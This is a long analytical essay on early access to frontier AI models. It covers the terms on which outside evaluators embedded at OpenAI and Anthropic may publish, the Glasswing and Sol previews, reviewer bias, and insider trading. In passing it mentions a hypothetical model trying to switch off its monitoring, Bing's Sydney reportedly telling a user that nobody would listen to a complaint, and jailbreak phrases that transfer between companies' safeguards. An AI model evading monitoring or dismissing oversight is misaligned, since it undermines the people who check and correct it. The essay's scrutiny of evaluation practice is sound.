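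According to one of Reuters's anonymous sources, the companies discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The ban would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would weaken Apollo's case for pooling expertise and make it harder to notice that two companies had the same problem. Companies could instead require an organization such as METR to send different staff to OpenAI and Anthropic.

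Some secrets also matter for safety. A model's design affects how much of its reasoning people can read, which is what the dismissed OpenAI researchers discussed with outsiders. An evaluator who isn't allowed to see the design can still test whether the reasoning is readable, but may not be able to explain why it has become harder to read.

### What the companies have signed

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

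Anthropic then gave METR better terms. Six METR employees got office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. The company can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may challenge them in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

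METR is on the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. Evaluators on the top two tiers will be able to publish without approval, though those on the middle tier will see less. Those on the lowest tier will investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started on the lowest tier with a review of one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It makes sense for a company to be cautious with people it does not know, but these evaluators need Anthropic's approval both to publish and to move up, so they have two reasons to avoid offending the company.

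OpenAI's agreements of 16 November gave evaluators less. Apollo's team of six will work there for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, and may withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons. It may not redact information simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

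Apollo can report what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer said that a model had tried to switch off its monitoring. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it could also keep a true story secret if no record survives. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limited Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

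Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project due to begin in early December. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation, and is taking no payment. It has editorial control of its report, apart from redactions, and will list which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined. It cannot publish results about internal-only models.

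This last restriction matters most for early access. Transluce will test at least one model that the public cannot use, and the public will not learn the results, so outsiders worried about the unreleased models that Mills described will get no answers from Transluce. An unredacted copy will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work. This is a safeguard if the committee acts on what it reads.

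| Agreement | What the company could do | What testers could say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve the report | That OpenAI had reviewed and approved it |
| METR's four-company report, early 2026 | Redact its own information, or leave in secret | Whether a redaction mattered to the conclusions |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI, July to August | Redact a broad summary | Nothing about the redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
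| METR at Anthropic, October | Make narrowly defined redactions | Why they disagreed with a redaction |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Redact evidence, or decline to confirm what employees said | How this limited the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November | Redact non-public information and bar results on internal-only models | Whether this affected the conclusions |

Anthropic gave METR most of what it had asked for on redactions. The OpenAI agreements let evaluators describe the limits of their work but fall short on interviews. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who discovered the German wiki incident, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships, according to an NPR report that MPR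 News republished.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include "responsible disclosure periods". These need a firm deadline as much as disclosure periods for software flaws do.

By early December, Apollo was already saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Von Arx's colleagues at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If they did, Apollo could still report that it did not know whether OpenAI's models work against their users and explain why, which would be more useful than saying nothing.

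### Testers without a contract

Many people test AI models without an invitation. They have not signed an NDA, so they can publish what they like. But they can usually study only released models, and they may break a company's terms of service by trying to make one misbehave. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could produce near-copies of film stills. He opened new accounts, and the company banned those too.

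In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), MIT researcher Shayne Longpre and his colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who research a model's safety in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. More than 100 researchers signed a letter asking for both protections, according to Mezha's *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report.

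Companies can object that a criminal and a researcher may type the same request for instructions to make a poison. Longpre and his colleagues suggested letting an independent body, such as a university, vet researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. Vetting by the companies themselves would be simpler, but they could then favour researchers unlikely to embarrass them.

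In 2025 Longpre and a larger group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which recommends that anyone who finds a flaw file a standard report explaining what went wrong and how to reproduce it. Developers would run programmes for receiving these reports, covering faults like bias as well as security holes, and a central body would pass each report to everyone the flaw affected. Sharing reports this way is especially useful for AI because a phrase that defeats one company's safeguards often works on its competitors' models too, so a researcher who tells only the first company leaves the others exposed.

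These proposals would make it safer for outsiders to speak about models they can already use. They would be little help with a model that exists only inside a company, although outsiders can sometimes find traces of one on the open web, as Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd did on the German wiki.

### Testers who did not know whom they were helping

Evaluators can keep secrets from their own contributors as well as from the public. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, which more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

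OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, along with their solutions. Many contributors had not known this. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote in January 2025 that six contributors had confirmed to her that they hadn't known, and that most of them were unsure they would have taken part if they had. Some mathematicians might reasonably decline to give one company a private advantage.

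Epoch's contract with OpenAI had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the time o3 was announced. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch "should have negotiated harder" for the right to tell contributors. He also said that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians, but not all, that an AI laboratory was funding the work, without naming it. Epoch could therefore have told all of them this from the start without breaking its promise to OpenAI, and they could have decided whether to work for an unnamed sponsor.

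The arrangement also made o3's score harder to trust. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and there is no good evidence that it trained on them. But a test works best when the developer has not seen the answers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have secrets to protect for this reason. The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch suggested several innocent explanations for the difference from the earlier score, including that OpenAI had used more computing power or a different set of problems.

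Some people have tested a new model without knowing it. In 2022 Microsoft tested a chatbot called Sydney on Bing users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times in 2024 that the trials had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 without approval from the safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI ran jointly. Microsoft denied this, then corrected itself, saying that small trials had included results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand.

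People need to know how far to trust a chatbot that might insult or mislead them, so a company that tests one on the public should tell them. Microsoft could have labelled Sydney experimental without mentioning GPT-4 or revealing OpenAI's plans. People don't expect the same notice of minor changes, such as a new shade of blue, which websites constantly test on visitors without telling them.

The Indian users had no NDA to stop them from speaking, and in November 2022 at least one complained on Microsoft's public support forum that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. When someone threatened to report it, the chatbot reportedly replied that nobody would listen. The post attracted little attention until February 2023, by which time Microsoft had opened the new Bing to testers elsewhere and journalists were writing about its outbursts.

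## Is it fair that chosen customers get the model first?

Many organisations wanted early access to a powerful AI model in 2026 and could not get it. Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a new model to a small group first, and the US government approved OpenAI's group. Both models were good at finding security flaws in software, so the choice of who got them affected which companies and countries could protect themselves first.

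### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to sell the model to the public. The company gave access to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not name the others, but said they built or maintained critical software.

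The organisations were to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software. After the preview, the organisations would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

Maintaining critical software is a reasonable criterion, but thousands of organisations meet it, and Anthropic did not explain how it picked about 50. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. Any sensible list would have included them anyway, because so much of the world's computing depends on their products. But outsiders could not check whether business ties had influenced the less obvious choices.

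On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a more precise reason for choosing them: for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also acknowledged that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had been poorly represented in the first group.

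Anthropic said the partners would share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and promised its own public report within 90 days. But the partners' agreements included confidentiality terms. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained to Anthropic that these prevented partners from warning anyone else about serious flaws. In a letter his office published in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action* (2026), he argued that a large hospital with access should be free to tell smaller hospitals with similar software what the model had found.

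Anthropic replied that there had never been a specific Glasswing NDA. It said partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset, partly because they feared attackers would target them (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). In mid-May, about five weeks into the programme, it began telling partners that they could share findings with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists or the public, as long as they disclosed flaws responsibly. Before then, a partner that wanted to warn a smaller company may have had to ask permission.

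The original list surprisingly left out the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks and power plants from hackers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the NSA was already using the model. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but the agency had lost more than a third of its staff, and Axios could not establish whether this had slowed its efforts to get access. According to Defense One (2026), CISA had the model by June, but the White House had still not set clear rules for using it.

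European officials also had to wait for access. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded it after learning that Mythos Preview had found flaws in systems European banks relied on, The Next Web reported. Anthropic agreed to give ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, access at the end of May. ENISA was the first EU body to get the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

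### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June but at first offered it to only about 20 customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the US government had asked for a limited preview and that the company had told officials who was taking part. But according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026), the government itself approved each customer individually. OpenAI called the customers "trusted partners" but did not publish their names or say how it had chosen them.

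OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected to it. It said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. According to TechCentral, Sam Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

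OpenAI said it had agreed because this was the best route to a wide release within weeks. It had also just seen the Commerce Department order Anthropic, on 12 June, to stop foreign nationals using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had taken both offline for everyone. On the day OpenAI announced Sol, the government let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

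While the chosen customers used Sol, CAISI tested it and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) reported that the government then approved a general release, which began on 9 July after the public had waited 13 days.

That wait did most people very little harm, but it's hard to see why the customers' names had to be secret. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview for defensive security work, but OpenAI's customers got Sol through OpenAI's ordinary programming tools and could presumably use it for any normal business purpose. If one of them was a software company, it had almost two weeks to build things its competitors could not, and those competitors had no way of knowing it had access.

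### How much was the head start worth?

The main argument for Glasswing is that repairing software takes longer than attacking it. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, criminals could have started looking for flaws on the same day as the companies responsible for fixing them. Early access for those companies also helps people who will never use the model. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the update protects a clinic in Nairobi as well as a bank in New York, if both install it.

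A small group is also easier to monitor. A company can check who its customers are, look into unusual requests and cut off anyone who misuses the model. OpenAI used its preview partly to learn whether Sol's safeguards were blocking legitimate work, which is easier to find out with 20 customers than with millions.

Even small groups are not perfectly secure. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), relayed reports that three people had gained unauthorised access to the model. Admitting more organisations makes a programme fairer but also harder to protect, because each new member is another possible source of leaks, as in the Meltdown and Spectre embargo.

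Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) is the best evidence of what the partners gained. By then, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as Anthropic's previous model had helped it find in an earlier version.

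Mozilla's result is especially useful evidence because Mozilla had fixed the flaws as well as finding them. Fixes came much more slowly in the more than 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic searched with the model. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14 per cent. Anthropic expected many more fixes because most of the usual 90 days remained, but some maintainers were so overwhelmed that they had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

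The general sale of GPT-5.6 Sol marks a rough end point for the head start. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. The table shows how many days each group had before Sol went on general sale.

| Who | When they could use Mythos Preview | Days before Sol's general release |
|---|---|---|
| Launch partners | Some weeks before 7 April | More than 93 |
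| The other original organisations | By 7 April | At least 93 |
| ENISA | After 31 May | Fewer than 39 |
| The June group | From 2 June, after security checks | At most 37 |
| Everyone else | No access | 0 |

A partner that reported a flaw on 7 April would have reached the 90-day deadline on 6 July, three days before the public got Sol. The original group therefore had just about enough time for the normal process of disclosing and fixing a flaw, but the June group did not, unless it worked unusually fast.

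Those figures probably understate the time defenders had before criminals got equivalent help. OpenAI trained Sol to refuse requests for attacks, and said that in tests Sol had not produced a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers by itself. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

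Organisations without Mythos Preview could still find and fix flaws. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. Aisle knew which flaws to look for, which makes finding them much easier, so its result does not show that the cheaper models could have replaced Mythos Preview. But it suggests that some of what the partners gained was available to anyone willing to put in the work.

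### Who decides whom to protect?

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. The article calls selective access a new centre of power because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. It adds that selective access lets the companies make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

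Schneier thinks Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, and that it was sensible to give the model first to the makers of widely used software. But he objects that a private company decided alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. He argues that the company will inevitably miss things, and that if it misses a flaw in a hospital's software, people who had no say in the decision will suffer.

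A published principle would help but still leave hard political choices. Suppose Anthropic promised to give democracies access first so they could defend themselves. It would have to decide which governments qualified, whether to cut off an ally that had begun rigging its elections, and what to tell a powerful dictatorship that demanded the access its neighbour had. A less ambitious promise to put trustworthy defenders first raises similar problems. An American company may think first of the firms whose software Americans use, while someone in a small country might expect their national cybersecurity agency to come first.

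Letting a government choose the customers does not automatically make the choice fairer. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, said of the GPT-5.6 preview, "No law. No process. No oversight", AsiaOne reported. The government was also discussing taking a stake in OpenAI, according to Quartz. An official who approves a company's customers should not also be negotiating a government stake in it. It would be better for a public body with no such interest to set and publish the criteria, and to hear appeals from organisations that were turned down.

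#### Rivals and poorer countries

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks but left out many other companies that sell security products. A security firm with the model can promise customers protection that a rival without it cannot. Axios raised the possibility that chosen firms would build products others couldn't match, but nobody has yet shown that this happened. Anthropic's decision in October to open wider access tiers, for which security teams can apply, should reduce the advantage. Admitting at least two competitors in each field from the start would also reduce it.

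In May, OpenAI offered a more open alternative called Daybreak, which let anyone request a scan of their code through a short form, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*. Organisations could get this help without being able to use the model for anything else. OpenAI still decided which requests to accept, but applicants did not need a contact there.

The problem is more serious for poorer countries. FinDev Gateway (2026) warned that models like Mythos would probably put them further behind in dealing with cyber risks. It cited the International Monetary Fund's finding that emerging and developing economies often have inadequate cybersecurity rules for finance. Many of their banks also lack the money and staff to use such a model even if Anthropic offers it.

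Anthropic's figure of 100 million people also puts small countries at a disadvantage. An attack on a national electricity grid that serves five million people could shut down the whole country and still affect far fewer people than that. Counting the people at risk is a good way to prevent the most harm overall, but someone who thinks every country has a claim to basic protection would reserve some early access for small countries.

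Early fixes may make some people less safe. Attackers can compare a program before and after an update to find the flaw it fixed, then attack anyone who has not installed it. A hospital that updates its computers once a year is more exposed after a wave of fixes than when nobody knew about the flaws. The flaws are still worth fixing, since attackers would eventually find many of them anyway, but organisations with early access have a reason to help slower ones catch up.

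Europe's experience shows that wealth does not guarantee access either. CEPS (2026), a Brussels research institute, complained that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had spent weeks petitioning a private American company for early access. CEPS wants the EU to be able to test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks itself rather than rely on developers' reports.

#### Claims that outsiders cannot check

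In April, Schneier complained that Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel" of successes without saying how often Mythos Preview reported flaws that did not exist. He argued that this mattered because a model that raises thousands of false alarms is less useful to an ordinary criminal, who would need skilled people to sort through them.

Anthropic partly answered him in its May update. The model had rated 6,202 suspected flaws in open-source software as high or critical, and reviewers had checked 1,752 of them. Of those, 1,587 were real and 9.4 per cent were false alarms. The reviewers agreed that 1,094 (62.4 per cent) were high or critical. Most of the flaws the model reported were therefore real, but it often overrated their severity. Six outside security firms did most of the checking, which makes the figures more credible, though Anthropic had chosen to work with them.

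Anthropic also made it possible to check some of its claims later. For many unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file describing the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company wrote it before April's announcement. This stops a company from inventing early discoveries afterwards, though it doesn't prove that the flaw was real or dangerous.

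These measures help outsiders judge how good the model is at finding flaws, but they don't show how Anthropic chose who got access. Anthropic could publish how many applicants it turned down, their industries and countries, and its usual reasons, without telling attackers which organisations were undefended.

### Reviewers who want to be invited back

AI companies also give early access to writers, programmers and video-makers who will tell the public about a new model. These people gain an advantage too. A review published on launch day attracts many more readers than one published a week later, and a programmer who has used a model for two weeks can sell courses on it before most others have had time to learn it.

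In July 2026 an OpenAI employee known online as roon wrote that early access was becoming an economic advantage, and that it made praise feel expected. The admission is notable because OpenAI itself gives out early access, though it doesn't show that the company punishes critics. A reviewer who depends on invitations still has a reason to write favorably, even if nobody has asked her to.

A company can also bias its reviews without changing any reviewer's mind. Suppose it invites ten people who tend to like its models and ten who tend to criticise them. For each later launch, it invites back all the admirers but only half the critics. By the fourth launch, about one critic will remain (10 × 0.5³ = 1.25), and nearly nine in ten reviewers will be admirers. Each review might be honest, but readers would get a misleading impression of what experts thought.

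#### The Sora protest

OpenAI had given several hundred artists access to Sora, its unreleased video generator. On 26 November 2024, a group of early users calling itself the PR Puppets rebelled by putting up a page on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with the model. OpenAI suspended access for all the early users about three hours later.

In an open letter, the group said OpenAI had promised them roles as testers and creative partners but was using them for publicity. They objected that artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion, and that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They said they were not against artists using AI. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or even use the tool. It released Sora to the public on 9 December.

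OpenAI's reply answers the complaint about pay fairly well, since the artists had agreed to the terms and got free use of an expensive tool. It answers the complaint about approval less well, because if a company chooses which videos the public sees, people will judge the model by its best results, and the artists' names will make that selection look like independent praise.

The artists didn't need to break their agreement to make their point, because they could have published their letter without giving away access. Opening a video generator to strangers for three hours did little obvious harm, but a Glasswing partner that did the same with Mythos Preview could have given criminals a tool for breaking into computers.

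#### When reviewers must disclose a connection

American consumer law already covers some of this. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, explains in its Endorsement Guides that people who endorse a product must disclose any connection with the seller that their audience would not expect and that could affect how much the audience trusts the endorsement. Payment and free products are obvious examples. Since 2023 the guides have also listed early access as a benefit that can create such a connection.

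The disclosure must be hard to miss and explain the connection well enough for people to judge its importance, though it need not give every detail. Both endorsers and the company can be responsible for leaving it out. The guides are not law, but the FTC uses them to decide which advertising is illegally deceptive.

In a similar case, Warner Bros. settled FTC charges in 2016 that it had paid popular YouTube users, and given them advance copies of a video game, to make favourable videos about it. According to the FTC, the company told them not to show any bugs and to disclose the sponsorship in the description below the video, where most viewers would see it only if they clicked for more. The videos had more than 5.5 million views.

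An AI company that does not pay its reviewers or tell them what to write behaves much better than one that does. Its early users should still say they had early access when they recommend the model. But this rule covers only endorsements, and a reviewer may help a company just as much by leaving out a fault as by praising the product.

### What recipients owe

Anyone who publishes an opinion of a model after using it early should disclose the early access, even where the law does not require it. Readers also need to know who paid for the access, whether the company saw the review before publication, and whether the reviewer agreed to avoid any subject. Someone still under embargo can wait until it ends. Bill Gates disclosed his early access to GPT-4 in his March 2023 essay, so readers could take it into account.

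Reviewers should also report the faults they find. They should tell the company first if a fault is dangerous, but readers deserve a review that includes the ordinary weaknesses. A programmer who praises a model for building an app in an hour, and leaves out the four attempts that failed, is misleading people who may pay for it. The company should make it easier for reviewers to be honest by promising not to withdraw access over an unfavourable review, and by occasionally choosing reviewers at random from a list of qualified people.

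Glasswing partners have a stronger duty to share what they learn, because Anthropic gave them free use of the model to protect the public. A partner that finds a flaw in someone else's software should tell the maker immediately. Until the flaw is fixed, the partner can often warn other users without explaining how to exploit it, for example by advising hospitals to disconnect a certain device from the internet. The partner may keep information about its own network private if nobody else faces the same danger.

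Partners with large engineering teams should also help fix the flaws they report. A volunteer who maintains a free program in the evenings may not be able to handle 50 new reports from a company that depends on the program, and the reports become dangerous if they leak before anyone acts on them. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write fixes. Their engineers could test each fix and send it to the volunteer with the report.

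## May people with early access profit from what they know?

Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people buy contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if OpenAI launches a product by Friday. Someone who knows the launch is on Tuesday can turn $1,000 into $5,000.

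OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the bets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which relays Wired's report. But Polymarket logs every trade on a public blockchain, so anyone can follow an account, called a wallet, without knowing who owns it.

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* recounts that Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, searched these records and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspicious, including bets on the release dates of Sora and GPT-5. In the 40 hours before OpenAI unveiled its ChatGPT browser in 2025, 13 new wallets staked $309,486 on the launch date. Another new wallet made more than $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return after OpenAI's board removed him in November 2023, and then became inactive.

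The warning signs were new accounts, large stakes, good timing and clusters of similar bets. None of these proves that a trader had inside information. The press had reported months earlier that OpenAI was building a browser, so an outsider could have made a good guess. One person could also own all 13 wallets. And because losing bets attract no attention, outsiders who were just lucky look suspicious afterwards.

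Even an accurate test can flag mostly innocent people when insiders are rare. Suppose 10,000 wallets bet on a launch and 20 belong to insiders. A test that flags 80 per cent of insiders and only 0.5 per cent of everyone else will pick out 16 insiders and about 50 outsiders. OpenAI could check its records of who knew what, but Unusual Whales could not. Neither article links the dismissed employee to any of the 77 positions.

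### What American law forbids

American insider-trading law developed from a general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities, such as shares. Courts therefore mostly ask whom the trader deceived.

Under the oldest rule, an employee who has material non-public information about her company must either disclose it or not trade the company's shares. She owes a duty to the shareholders and would deceive them if she traded with them without disclosing what she knows. She usually has no right to disclose the information, so she has to wait until it is public. The same duty can bind lawyers, consultants and other contractors whom the company trusts with confidential information.

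This rule did not cover James O'Hagan, a partner in a law firm whose client was planning to buy the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options before the bid became public and made more than $4 million. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) the Supreme Court held that he had defrauded his firm and its client by secretly using their information. Under this reasoning, known as the misappropriation theory, a trader who tells the source of the information that he plans to trade does not deceive it, an odd consequence that the Court accepted.

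Under *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), someone who trades on an insider's tip is liable only if the insider breached a duty by giving it for personal benefit and the trader knew or should have known this. A former officer of Equity Funding had told Raymond Dirks, a financial analyst, that fraud had inflated the assets of the company, which sold life insurance. Dirks investigated and told clients, who sold their shares. The Court cleared him because his source had wanted to expose the fraud, not to profit. The Court later confirmed that giving a tip to a relative who trades can count as a personal benefit.

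*SEC v. Panuwat* extended the misappropriation theory to trading in a company that the secret was not about. In August 2016 Matthew Panuwat learned that Pfizer was about to buy his employer, the drug company Medivation. Within minutes he bought options on the stock of Incyte, a similar company, whose shares rose when the deal became public. He made about $107,000, and in 2024 a jury found him liable. Medivation's policy expressly barred employees from using its secrets to trade other companies' securities, so the case against him was stronger than it would be against many employees.

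### Do the same rules cover prediction markets?

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates prediction markets in the United States. In February 2026 it warned that a trader may break the law by using confidential information in breach of a duty to an employer, or by betting on an event she can influence, according to Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026).

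In the first criminal prosecution for insider trading on a prediction market, a soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, is accused of using classified information to bet on the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors say he made a profit of $409,881 on about $30,000. He has pleaded not guilty. On 26 October Judge Margaret Garnett ruled that the misappropriation theory applies under commodities law as well as securities law, as Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) explains. The prosecution relies heavily on NDAs that Van Dyke signed, so the ruling also matters to AI testers. Jury selection was due to begin on 7 December, according to Știrile ProTV's *Polymarket a alertat justiţia în cazul soldatului de elită*.

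Garnett left for trial the question of whether the contracts were "swaps", as the commodities fraud charge requires. To qualify, they must concern an event associated with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. Van Dyke's lawyers say a military operation is not inherently economic. Prosecutors reply that investors in Venezuelan debt could have used the contracts to protect themselves, according to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026). The launch of a major AI model should be an easier case, because the developer's competitors and suppliers could gain or lose a great deal of money.

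A case against a Google engineer more closely resembles OpenAI's. In May 2026 prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo over bets on Google's list of the year's most popular searches. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he risked about $2.75 million and made $1.2 million. TecnoAndroid's *Polymarket, la difesa dell'ingegnere Google* reports that his lawyers argue the contracts were ordinary bets and that American law does not reach a foreigner trading from Zurich.

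Prosecutors have also charged both men with wire fraud, which does not require a swap but does require the secret to be a kind of property. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that confidential business information qualifies as property only if it has commercial value to the company. A launch date that OpenAI hides from its competitors probably has that value.

Exchanges can punish traders without going to court. Kalshi suspended a video editor who worked for the YouTube star MrBeast for two years and made him pay $20,397.58 over bets related to the channel, according to Willkie's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026). His employer then fired him.

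### A tester who bets against security companies

Suppose a contracted tester learns that an unreleased model can find serious software flaws for a few dollars each. She expects shares in security companies to fall when the developer announces it, so she pays $5,000 for put options that let her sell 1,000 shares in one of them at $100 each. After the announcement the shares drop to $88, and her options are worth $12,000, a profit of $7,000.

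She owes the security company's shareholders nothing, so the oldest rule does not apply. The misappropriation theory probably does, because she secretly used information the developer gave her in confidence. Panuwat's case suggests that the theory applies even though the information came from a different company.

Her lawyers would have two reasonable defences. The first is that she promised to keep a secret but never promised not to trade. A trial judge accepted a similar argument from the investor Mark Cuban in 2009, but an appeals court revived the case, and a jury eventually cleared him. The second is that the information was not material to the security company. A model that finds flaws cheaply might help such companies, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to two of them.

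| Change to the facts | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Her NDA also forbids trading on what she learns | The first defence fails |
| She tells the developer beforehand that she will trade | She has not deceived it, though it may dismiss her |
| She tips off her brother, who buys the options | Both may be liable if he knows how she got the information |
| A stranger overhears her on a train and trades | The stranger probably does nothing illegal |
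| She discovers the ability in a model already on sale | She may trade, because she used no secret |
| She bets on the release date on Polymarket | Commodities law applies if the contract is a swap |
| She tests models for a US government agency | She owes the government a duty not to trade on what she learns there |

The stranger on the train is in a similar position to Barry Switzer, an American football coach. At an athletics meeting in 1981, Switzer overheard a businessman discussing a company's future. Switzer and his friends bought shares, and a court found that they had not broken the law.

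Buying the options would damage the tester's work, whatever a court decided. She would then make money if the developer released the model soon and the announcement alarmed investors. If she found a fault that would delay the launch, reporting it could cost her $5,000. Developers should therefore ban testers from trading in any company their findings could affect, and evaluators such as METR have good reason to impose the same ban.

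### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changes

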